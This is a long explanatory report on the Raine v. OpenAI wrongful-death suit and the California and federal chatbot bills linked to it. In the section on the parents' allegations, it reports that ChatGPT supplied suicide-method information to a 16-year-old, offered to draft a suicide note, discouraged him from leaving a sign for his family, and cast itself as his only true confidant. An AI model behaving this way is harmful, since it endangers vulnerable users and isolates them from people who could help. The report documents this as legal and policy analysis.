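# Raine v. OpenAI and chatbot legislation: California SB 243, AB 1064 and the federal GUARD Act

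## The Raine lawsuit and what it alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it on 26 August 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. They are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that the chatbot's design caused their son's death. OpenAI denies this, and no court has yet decided the question.

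Four bills are linked to the case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one California bill, SB 243, in October 2025 and vetoed another, AB 1064, the same day. SB 1119, called Adam's Law, is the 2026 successor to AB 1064, and the GUARD Act is a bill in Congress. The bills differ considerably in which products they cover and what they require of companies. The details of the Raines' allegations therefore matter, because a rule written for one kind of chatbot or failure might not cover Adam's case.

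### The legal claims

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Adam's parents sue for wrongful death on their own behalf. As his successors, they also bring a survival action, which covers the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. Four other claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Two of these rest on strict liability, under which plaintiffs must show that a defect caused harm but not that the maker was careless, and two rest on negligence, which does require showing carelessness. Each pair includes one claim for dangerous design and one for failure to warn of the danger. The remaining claim invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices.

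The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Altman personally, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the Raines did not yet know. The parents want damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to adopt safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Legislators were considering roughly the same requirements for all chatbot companies.

### What the parents say happened

OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, not as a companion. According to the Raines, Adam began using it in September 2024 for schoolwork in geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He also asked about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began to write about loneliness and about feeling nothing after a death in the family, and in December he disclosed suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025 and offered to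 draft a suicide note in April.

The plaintiffs also allege that the chatbot drew Adam away from people who might have helped him. When he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT replied with a request not to do so and offered the conversation instead as "the first place where someone actually sees you". The plaintiffs' lawyers selected these passages from thousands of chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), its public account of its response, OpenAI objects that the excerpts are selective and need context, but does not call them false.

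The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, a later version that keeps the same seven claims, has the fullest account of what OpenAI's own systems detected. OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages for dangerous content. According to the Raines' lawyers, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user between conversations, included his age, 16. Yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, and nobody alerted his parents, who learned of the chats only when they searched his devices after his death.

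The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored zero for self-harm risk. The Raines present this as one more failure, and it is. But it also suggests that a legal duty to act on what the software detects would be only as good as the detector. The Raines have a stronger argument in the hundreds of earlier messages the system had flagged, which were enough to show that something was wrong even without the last picture.

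Both versions of the complaint accuse Altman of rushing out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, at the expense of safety testing. The amended version adds the more serious charge that OpenAI loosened its rules on purpose. The lawyers write that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, it was programmed to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

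That sequence suggests, but does not show, that the rule change drove the increase, since a boy in a worsening crisis might have written more under any rules. The lawyers also acknowledge that the May 2024 instruction still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. They argue that no system could both stay in the conversation whatever happened and never reinforce what the user said. As a general claim this seems too strong, because human counsellors do both. Whether a chatbot can do both over thousands of messages is a separate question, on which OpenAI had made a concession of its own.

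### OpenAI's defence

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicidal intent by giving a hotline number, as it should, yet much later in the same conversation give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI added that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimate its severity.

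In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. The statement also bears on the complaint that nobody was alerted. Human reviewers may refer a case to the police when a user threatens other people, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases because, it said, conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. One may disagree with where OpenAI drew that line, but any law that requires a company to notify someone has to address this privacy concern.

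The Raines' lawyers treat the statement as an admission. Their amended complaint pairs it with test results from the technical report that OpenAI published with its next model, GPT-5, in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score in the category for self-harm instructions when OpenAI's testers asked it one question at a time, but its success rate fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Because the numbers are OpenAI's own, they are probably the best evidence in the complaint that the weakness was general and not peculiar to Adam's chats, though they don't show when the company found out about it.

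OpenAI filed its formal answer in court on 25 November 2025, focusing mostly on causation. In passages quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it, and that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the product for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to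 act".

The terms-of-use argument looks weak as a moral defence, whatever its legal force, because the people most likely to break the rule are the ones it is meant to protect. The history of earlier suicidal thoughts is a more serious defence. If a jury accepts it, the Raines would have to show that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse, which is harder to prove than that it created one. The transcripts, which OpenAI gave to the court under seal, could help settle this. According to the company, by 17 December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

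The two sides disagree less about the referrals than it seems. The Raines' lawyers concede in their first complaint that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, though they call these perfunctory. As Nhando (2026) summarises it in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, the family's case is that a user could easily get past them. The dispute is therefore over whether pointing someone to a hotline is enough when the conversation then continues.

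A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls within a month and route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The controls, released in September 2025, let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager may be in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar alert for adults, who can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify.

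The parental alert is the change most relevant to the facts the Raines describe. It would have reached them only if they had known to set it up, and they say they had no idea what their son was using ChatGPT for. OpenAI also offers the alert voluntarily, so it can change or withdraw it unless a law forbids that.

### Where the case stands

By early December 2026 no ruling on liability, trial date or settlement in the Raines' case appears to have become public. Developments have been mostly procedural. Seven other plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025 over deaths and mental health crises, and their lawyers asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts related cases from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on 3 February, granted the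 request, grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. The pause also stopped any new challenge to the complaints, which is one reason there is so little to report on the law.

The group of cases, which includes the Raines', has since grown. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026),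 in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare to the claims that states had recently settled with Meta.

In 2024, before the Raine suit, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She agreed to settle in January 2026. Legislators had both families' cases in mind, and it is not always easy to tell which one motivated a given bill.

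### The family's advocacy and the language of the bills

Matthew and Maria Raine have pressed their case in public as well as in court. They set up the Adam Raine Foundation, named after their son. On the day of the filing, MLex's *Parents of California teen sue OpenAI, Altman alleging ChatGPT caused suicide* (2025) quoted its aim of "educating parents and families on the dangers of ChatGPT companionship". Matthew testified before a US Senate subcommittee three weeks later, on 16 September 2025. Maria, a therapist, spoke in Sacramento in support of new state legislation in April 2026, as Wolffe reported in *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*.

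Companionship is difficult to define in legislation. California's bills regulate companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. SB 243 and AB 1064 define the term differently, and whether they cover a homework helper that turned into a confidant depends on the wording. The company that makes such a chatbot available to users in California is its operator. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using what it calls AI companions, a term it defines separately. Under AB 1064, a company could not offer minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms listed in the bill, meaning that its maker could foresee it causing them.

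Any rule for minors requires a way to identify them. Age assurance covers every method of doing so, from an age signal sent by the device to an identity check. If the amended complaint is right, ChatGPT's memory already indicated that Adam was a minor. A private right of action lets people harmed by a violation sue under the law themselves, without waiting for the government. The Raines are instead suing under general law on defective products and negligence, but a statute with a private right of action would give later families a specific rule to cite. In Congress, a markup is the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber.

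The lawsuit could have influenced a bill in any of three ways. Legislators may have cited it in the record, as State Senator Steve Padilla did one day after the filing in a letter published by the California State Senate (2025). They may have added a provision because of it, or kept one they would otherwise have dropped. Or the Raines may have intervened by testifying or lobbying for particular language. A citation is the easiest to find but the weakest evidence of influence, because politicians readily attach a well-known death to a bill they already meant to pass. A change in the text is better evidence if it came after 26 August 2025 and something besides the date connects it to the case. Testimony proves that the family took part, but not that anyone changed a vote or a clause as a result.

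## SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law

SB 243 was more than halfway through the California legislature before the Raine lawsuit was filed. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced it with fellow senator Josh Becker on 30 January 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), the bill's first committee hearing was on 8 April, three days before Adam died, and the full Senate passed it 28 to 5 on 3 June.

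The bill grew out of an earlier suicide, that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after months of conversations, many of them sexual, with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written by staff for the April hearing, recounts his case at length. His mother, Megan Garcia, testified for the bill at several hearings and joined Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento on 8 July. According to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025), she said the chatbot had never referred her son to a crisis hotline and "never broke character and never said, 'I'm not a human, I'm an AI.'"

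Two of the bill's main requirements, crisis referrals and reminders that the chatbot is not human, directly address those failures. They fit the Raines' allegations less well. The Raines' lawyers concede that ChatGPT pointed Adam to crisis resources, and the case does not depend on whether he mistook it for a person.

### Padilla's letter

The day after the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. In the letter, which the California State Senate published, he told Adam's story, quoted OpenAI's concession about long conversations and cited its figure of more than 9 million weekly ChatGPT users in California. He concluded that it was "not only appropriate but also necessary" for SB 243 to keep covering general-purpose chatbots.

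The bill had covered general-purpose chatbots since at least March, and trade groups had spent months trying to have them excluded. In July the Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2025), objected that tools for tutoring or mock interviews could count as companions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected this argument in *Companion chatbots* (2025), seven weeks before the Raine lawsuit. They called it "essential" to include general-purpose chatbots, citing people who had formed intense attachments to them, including a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT.

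Padilla was therefore using new evidence to defend a provision already in the bill, just before several others were removed. The provision stayed in, which was probably the Raine case's most important effect on SB 243, although nobody has shown that it would have been removed without the letter.

The case appears only briefly in the rest of the legislative record. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, adds one sentence about a Southern California teenager and ChatGPT after much longer accounts of three earlier cases. In September, Padilla's own statement in the analyses still cited only the Florida death.

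### The amendments of 4 September

Eight days after the letter, the Assembly amended the bill for the last time. The table compares the July text with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the text Governor Newsom signed.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Text of 4 September, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start of each interaction and every three hours | For all users, only if a reasonable person would take it for a human; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours |
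| Tactics to increase use | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a crisis referral | A protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including a crisis referral |
| Sexual content | No rule | For known minors, reasonable measures against explicit images and against urging sexual conduct |
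| Annual report | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator issued crisis referrals, and which protocols it has; starts in July 2027 |
| Audits | Regular and independent, with a public summary | None |
| Exempt products | Customer-service bots | Also some business and productivity bots, video-game bots and smart speakers |
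| Private right of action | Yes | Yes |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but two strengthened it. The protocol now has to address what the chatbot itself produces, which is closer to the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods. The other change added a rule on sexual content, three weeks after a leak about Meta's chatbots and children. The timing suggests that legislators made both changes in response to the news, but it is the only evidence, since neither of the staff analyses written after the amendments gives a reason.

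Pressure for cuts also came from outside the industry. In July the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) warned that the reporting duty might violate the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report on categories of speech. Padilla had told the committee he was interested in narrowing the duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the ban on unpredictable rewards also regulated speech and would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, cites two people briefed on the matter who said that Padilla's side had also consulted Newsom's office on the amendments.

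### Why the bill's supporters and opponents changed places

Within days, several of the bill's best-known backers withdrew their support. In a letter of 7 September, Haworth (2025), the executive director of Tech Oversight California, objected to the narrower notices, the loss of audits, the new exemptions and the wait until 2027 for reports. She also objected that the protections for minors now applied only when an operator knew a user's age, which she said companies "can easily ignore". She wrote that the amended bill would give parents "a false sense of protection", and later called it "worse than doing nothing", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

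The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. In February, Common Sense Media (2025) had praised the bill for restricting harmful engagement tactics and making operators report harm. The paediatricians had also praised its limits on manipulative rewards. The amendments removed those limits and weakened the reporting requirements. Without audits and other protections, the paediatricians now wrote, the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture".

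Some of the criticism was overstated. The video-game exemption does not cover bots that can discuss mental health or self-harm, and the smart-speaker exemption does not cover devices that sustain a relationship with the user. The bill's remedies are also in addition to those under other laws, which addresses Haworth's worry that it might limit people's routes to compensation. Her points about audits and knowledge of age are stronger. Without an auditor, the public has to rely largely on what operators report about themselves.

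CCIA, by contrast, moved from opposing the bill to supporting it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) still listed it as an opponent on 10 September. Five days later, CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) called SB 243 "more targeted" than AB 1064. By the time the bill was signed, CCIA supported it, and CalMatters quoted its explanation that the law would make children safer without "creating an overbroad ban on AI products".

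That support was partly tactical, since AB 1064 was the ban CCIA had in mind. But CCIA had also won much of what it asked for in July, including fewer notices and no audits. SB 243 still covered general-purpose chatbots and kept the private right of action, which CCIA had wanted to replace with enforcement by the state attorney general. Other industry groups were not satisfied. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, asked Newsom to veto both bills and warned that SB 243 would invite "speculative lawsuits".

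Padilla defended the result as the most he could get. "I, of course, would want the strongest possible protections we could have," he told Lima-Strong, but a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law. He wanted rules in force by January, and argued that lawmakers had "missed a window" with social media and should not miss another. He also backed AB 1064 and hoped Newsom would sign both bills. This is a reasonable defence of passing a weaker bill, though it doesn't explain why each cut was necessary.

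The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the changes by 33 to 3 the next day. Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Garcia welcomed the law in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, saying that companion chatbots would no longer be able to discuss suicide with children or vulnerable people. The law is weaker than that description, because it requires a protocol for preventing such content but does not require that the protocol succeed.

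TechNet, a trade group that counts OpenAI among its members, opposed SB 243 to the end, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). OpenAI later announced a ballot initiative on chatbots that, in Senator Steve Padilla's view, would have locked SB 243's protections into the state constitution. He called it "designed to hijack my legislation" in *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, published by his office. If he read the initiative correctly, OpenAI had come to prefer SB 243 to anything stronger.

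### How the law would apply to the Raines' allegations

The law took effect more than eight months after Adam's death, so his parents cannot rely on it in their lawsuit.

SB 243 would probably have covered ChatGPT. The act's definition depends on whether a chatbot "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions, and ChatGPT's memory helps it do that. OpenAI might invoke the exemption for productivity tools, but that applies only to a bot "used only for" the listed purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the act might cover even a hotel's virtual concierge. OpenAI could also point out that the bill's legislative analyses contrast companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", but the committee's explicit statement that such models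 belong in the bill seems the better guide.

The suicide and self-harm protocol would have been the most important duty. OpenAI would cite ChatGPT's crisis referrals as evidence that it had one. The Raines could reply that the act requires a protocol for *preventing* self-harm content, and that OpenAI had done the reverse by dropping its rule of refusing to discuss the subject. The act does not specify whether a protocol that repeatedly fails still meets the requirement, so much would depend on the court's interpretation. The act also requires operators to publish details of the protocol, which might have revealed the alleged rule changes before a lawsuit did.

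The duties towards minors apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The age allegedly stored in ChatGPT's memory gives the Raines a good argument that OpenAI knew, but OpenAI could answer that the company does not know every detail in its chatbot's memory. Padilla's 2026 follow-up bill, SB 300, would specify "actual knowledge", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That wording would not settle whether information held by the chatbot counts as the operator's knowledge.

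Even if OpenAI had known that Adam was a minor, the act would have given him little extra protection. OpenAI would have had to tell him that ChatGPT was an AI and, in a continuing interaction, remind him every three hours to take a break. The act does not define a continuing interaction, so someone who opened the app hundreds of times a day for short exchanges might never have seen the reminder. OpenAI would also have had to warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The act would not have required the company to end a conversation or alert Adam's parents. In July the Assembly privacy committee's staff had written that the protocol "must include immediate interruption of the interaction", but the signed text does not require this. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's separate provisions on minors.

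The July version would have suited the Raines better in two respects. Its rule against encouraging more use came closest to their complaint that ChatGPT kept Adam talking and drew him away from his family. Its annual report would also have counted the suicidal messages OpenAI detected, including any of Adam's. Under the signed law, the report counts only the referrals the company issued, so it would omit any message that the software flagged but that led to no referral.

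Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Assembly judiciary committee gave the example of a chatbot that fails to provide a crisis referral to a user who then has a mental health episode. That is close to Setzer's case but not to Adam's, because ChatGPT did provide referrals. The Raines would have had to show that some other violation caused his death, and they already face the same dispute over causation. Even if a court had treated all 377 of Adam's flagged messages as separate violations, the minimum would have been $377,000, and damages for a death could well exceed that.

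### Did the lawsuit give the bill momentum?

Several news reports credited Adam's case with helping the bill pass. Bellan (2025), in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*, wrote that the bill "gained momentum" after his death, and SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that many had opposed the bill but that it then attracted a lot of support.

The votes only modestly support this. The Senate majority grew from 28–5 in June to 33–3 in September, but the bill had never been in obvious trouble. Its three Senate committees approved it without a vote against, and two Assembly committees passed it by 11 to 1 and 9 to 1 before the lawsuit. The September vote was also on a milder bill, which CCIA was coming to accept. Support among advocacy groups fell after the lawsuit because of the amendments.

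Other events also added to the pressure for legislation. On 14 August, twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported on leaked Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A letter to Meta published by Senator Schatz's office (2025) shows that Congress knew about the leak within days. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and California's attorney general told OpenAI that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effects on young users. Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*, listed these events alongside the Setzer and Raine lawsuits without singling any of them out. That seems right, because although the Raine case made the danger of general-purpose chatbots harder to dismiss, the bill would probably have passed in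 some form without it.

Adam's parents do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 243. On 6 October they joined 153 other bereaved parents in urging Newsom to sign two child-safety bills, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025). Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that the chatbot bill they wanted was AB 1064.

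## AB 1064, its veto, and Adam's Law of 2026

AB 1064 was stricter than SB 243, which regulates how operators handle dangerous conversations. It would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot unless they could rule out certain dangers beforehand. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from Orinda, introduced the bill in February 2025, and Common Sense Media sponsored it.

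AB 1064 began as a much broader bill. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the first version also covered social scoring and some facial recognition, and required parents' written consent before companies trained AI on a child's data. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 12 in June. On 5 September, ten days after the Raines sued, the Senate narrowed it to companion chatbots, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

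The final text, archived in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defined a companion chatbot by three features, all of which it had to have. It remembered earlier sessions in order to personalise the conversation, asked emotional questions that went beyond answering the user, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator could not offer such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

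- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting validation of the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
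- pursuing engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards

The bill would have made it a violation to offer a chatbot that failed this test, so the state attorney general could have acted before anyone was harmed. The penalty would have been $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could also have sued for actual and punitive damages.

### The Raine case in the bill

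The September amendments also added findings, which give legislators' reasons for a bill. One summarised the allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, next to a finding on Megan Garcia's case. Another stated that safeguards weaken in long conversations and cited "industry statements", presumably including the concession OpenAI published the day the lawsuit was filed.

The finding on Adam closely matches a passage in a letter from the bill's supporters, including Common Sense Media, so one was probably copied from the other. The lawsuit therefore changed the bill's text, but it does not explain why the Senate narrowed the bill at the same time. Supporters attributed this to the state's budget problems, and legislative staff wrote that the narrowing removed provisions opponents had objected to.

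In the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that includes the veto message, staff also wrote that the bill's definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships". Their example was the version of ChatGPT that Adam had used.

The Senate passed AB 1064 by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly approved the final version by 60 to 8. Matthew and Maria Raine then wrote to Newsom, "We believe AB 1064 will help save young lives in our state." In the letter, which Common Sense Media quoted on 6 October, they said they should have been spending the autumn preparing Adam for his next school year and his driving licence, but were instead trying to stop the same thing happening to another child.

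### Would it have banned chatbots for minors?

The industry's main objection was that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the standard. A coalition led by CCIA argued that the bill "effectively BANS" such products for anyone under 18. For example, a chatbot that answered a question about healthy eating might inadvertently encourage a teenager's eating disorder, and its operator would be liable. It was also unclear how a chatbot should put accuracy first when a seven-year-old asked whether Santa Claus was real.

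CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), which TechNet co-signed, added that the definition might cover "effectively all chatbots", since even asking whether a user needed anything could count as an emotional question. It also argued that the bill would violate minors' First Amendment right to receive information and push companies towards intrusive age checks.

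Bauer-Kahan replied, in her office's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, that the bill was "not going after these learning benefits", only the harm. This stated her aim but not how an operator could prove its chatbot safe enough. If any predictable failure made a chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harm, ChatGPT would not have passed, given GPT-4o's results in OpenAI's own multi-turn tests.

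However, a companion chatbot had to have all three features, so an operator could have offered minors a version without one of them. CCIA acknowledged that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" would lack the first feature. A version of ChatGPT that kept no memory of past conversations would have been less useful, but teenagers could still have used it for homework. The bill would therefore probably have kept minors from using ChatGPT as Adam knew it, but it would not necessarily have banned every chatbot.

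### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He began his veto message by acknowledging "a handful of disturbing instances" of inappropriate or dangerous interactions, and wrote that society had a responsibility to address them. He did not name Adam or any other child.

Governor Newsom's first argument for vetoing AB 1064 was that SB 243 already addressed chatbot safety. He cited its suicide protocols, reporting duty and protections for minors, and wrote that it required operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material", though the law requires only reasonable measures to do so. The argument was a weak answer to the Raines because SB 243 would not have required OpenAI to end Adam's conversations or tell his parents about them.

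Newsom's second reason for the veto was a more cautious version of the industry's objection: the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He added that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, which they cannot do if the law keeps them from using it. This is a good reason to let teenagers use chatbots in general, but a weaker one for letting them use a chatbot that can encourage self-harm. He also promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a new bill that would build on SB 243.

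Supporters blamed lobbying for the veto. Common Sense Media titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*. In a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Bauer-Kahan said the industry had "successfully lobbied against AB 1064" and named Adam among the children who had died.

The industry lobbied against AB 1064, and Newsom's main reason for vetoing it was also the industry's main argument. But he may simply have found the argument convincing. He did not repeat the coalition's points about free speech, private lawsuits or lost tax revenue, and he signed SB 243 even though TechNet opposed that bill too.

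### From rival ballot measures to SB 1119

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed competing ballot measures, then merged them on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the combined measure, it would have required age assurance and parental controls, and prohibited chatbots that fostered emotional dependency and advertising aimed at children. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that it also provided for alerts to parents.

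OpenAI's alliance with Common Sense Media on the ballot measure was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED noted in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Critics objected both to the measure and to OpenAI's part in it. The advocacy group Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Business groups also preferred to negotiate in the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold.

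Adam's Law derives partly from a proposal that OpenAI had supported. Legislators used much of that proposal's framework in two nearly identical bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Assembly members Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

Maria Raine testified twice before a Senate committee on 20 April 2026, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). She spoke first in support of SB 903, a separate bill to stop AI from acting as a therapist. As a licensed clinical social worker, she said, she must act when a client reveals a plan for self-harm. When Adam told ChatGPT of such a plan, she said, "there was no mandatory reporting" and nobody contacted his parents. She said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as Adam had.

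In her testimony on SB 1119, she welcomed the bill's limits on flattery and on tactics to keep children engaged, along with its crisis protocols, parental controls, time limits and public reporting of incidents. She did not mention its alerts to parents, but Wolffe reported that at a news conference that day she complained that "no one was notified".

Her testimony did not persuade Senator Kelly Seyarto, a member of the committee. He called what had happened "abhorrent" but withheld his vote because he thought the private right of action would encourage frivolous lawsuits.

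The industry no longer argued that the bill was a ban. The California Chamber of Commerce's representative welcomed its general approach of allowing minors to use AI tools, but the Chamber opposed the bill unless amended. TechNet also opposed it unless amended, arguing that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, that terms such as "excessively sycophantic" were too vague, and that one set of time limits could not suit every product. It also objected to the return of independent audits, which it said the legislature had removed from SB 243 "following industry engagement".

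### The final changes and OpenAI's endorsement

Legislators changed SB 1119 considerably over the summer. The June text required an operator to alert a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. The final text requires action only when the operator finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, and alerting the parent is one of two ways to comply. They also removed punitive damages, made audits less frequent, and replaced the ban on excessive sycophancy with a list of specific behaviours, an approach the Chamber's coalition had suggested. Some changes made the bill stricter, such as turning off push notifications by default at all hours instead of only at certain times.

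OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, the day it passed. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised its age checks, audits, parental tools and crisis support, and welcomed that it preserved "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with some similar protections, so the law would probably disrupt the company less than AB 1064 would have.

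Politico reported that Altman had contacted Newsom about the bill. According to Gizmodo, it was unclear whether he had any part in the changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly the week before the vote. Wicks said that the bill's authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders". There is no public account of who asked for which amendment, so one cannot tell whether OpenAI agreed to support the bill in exchange for the changes or decided to support it after they were made.

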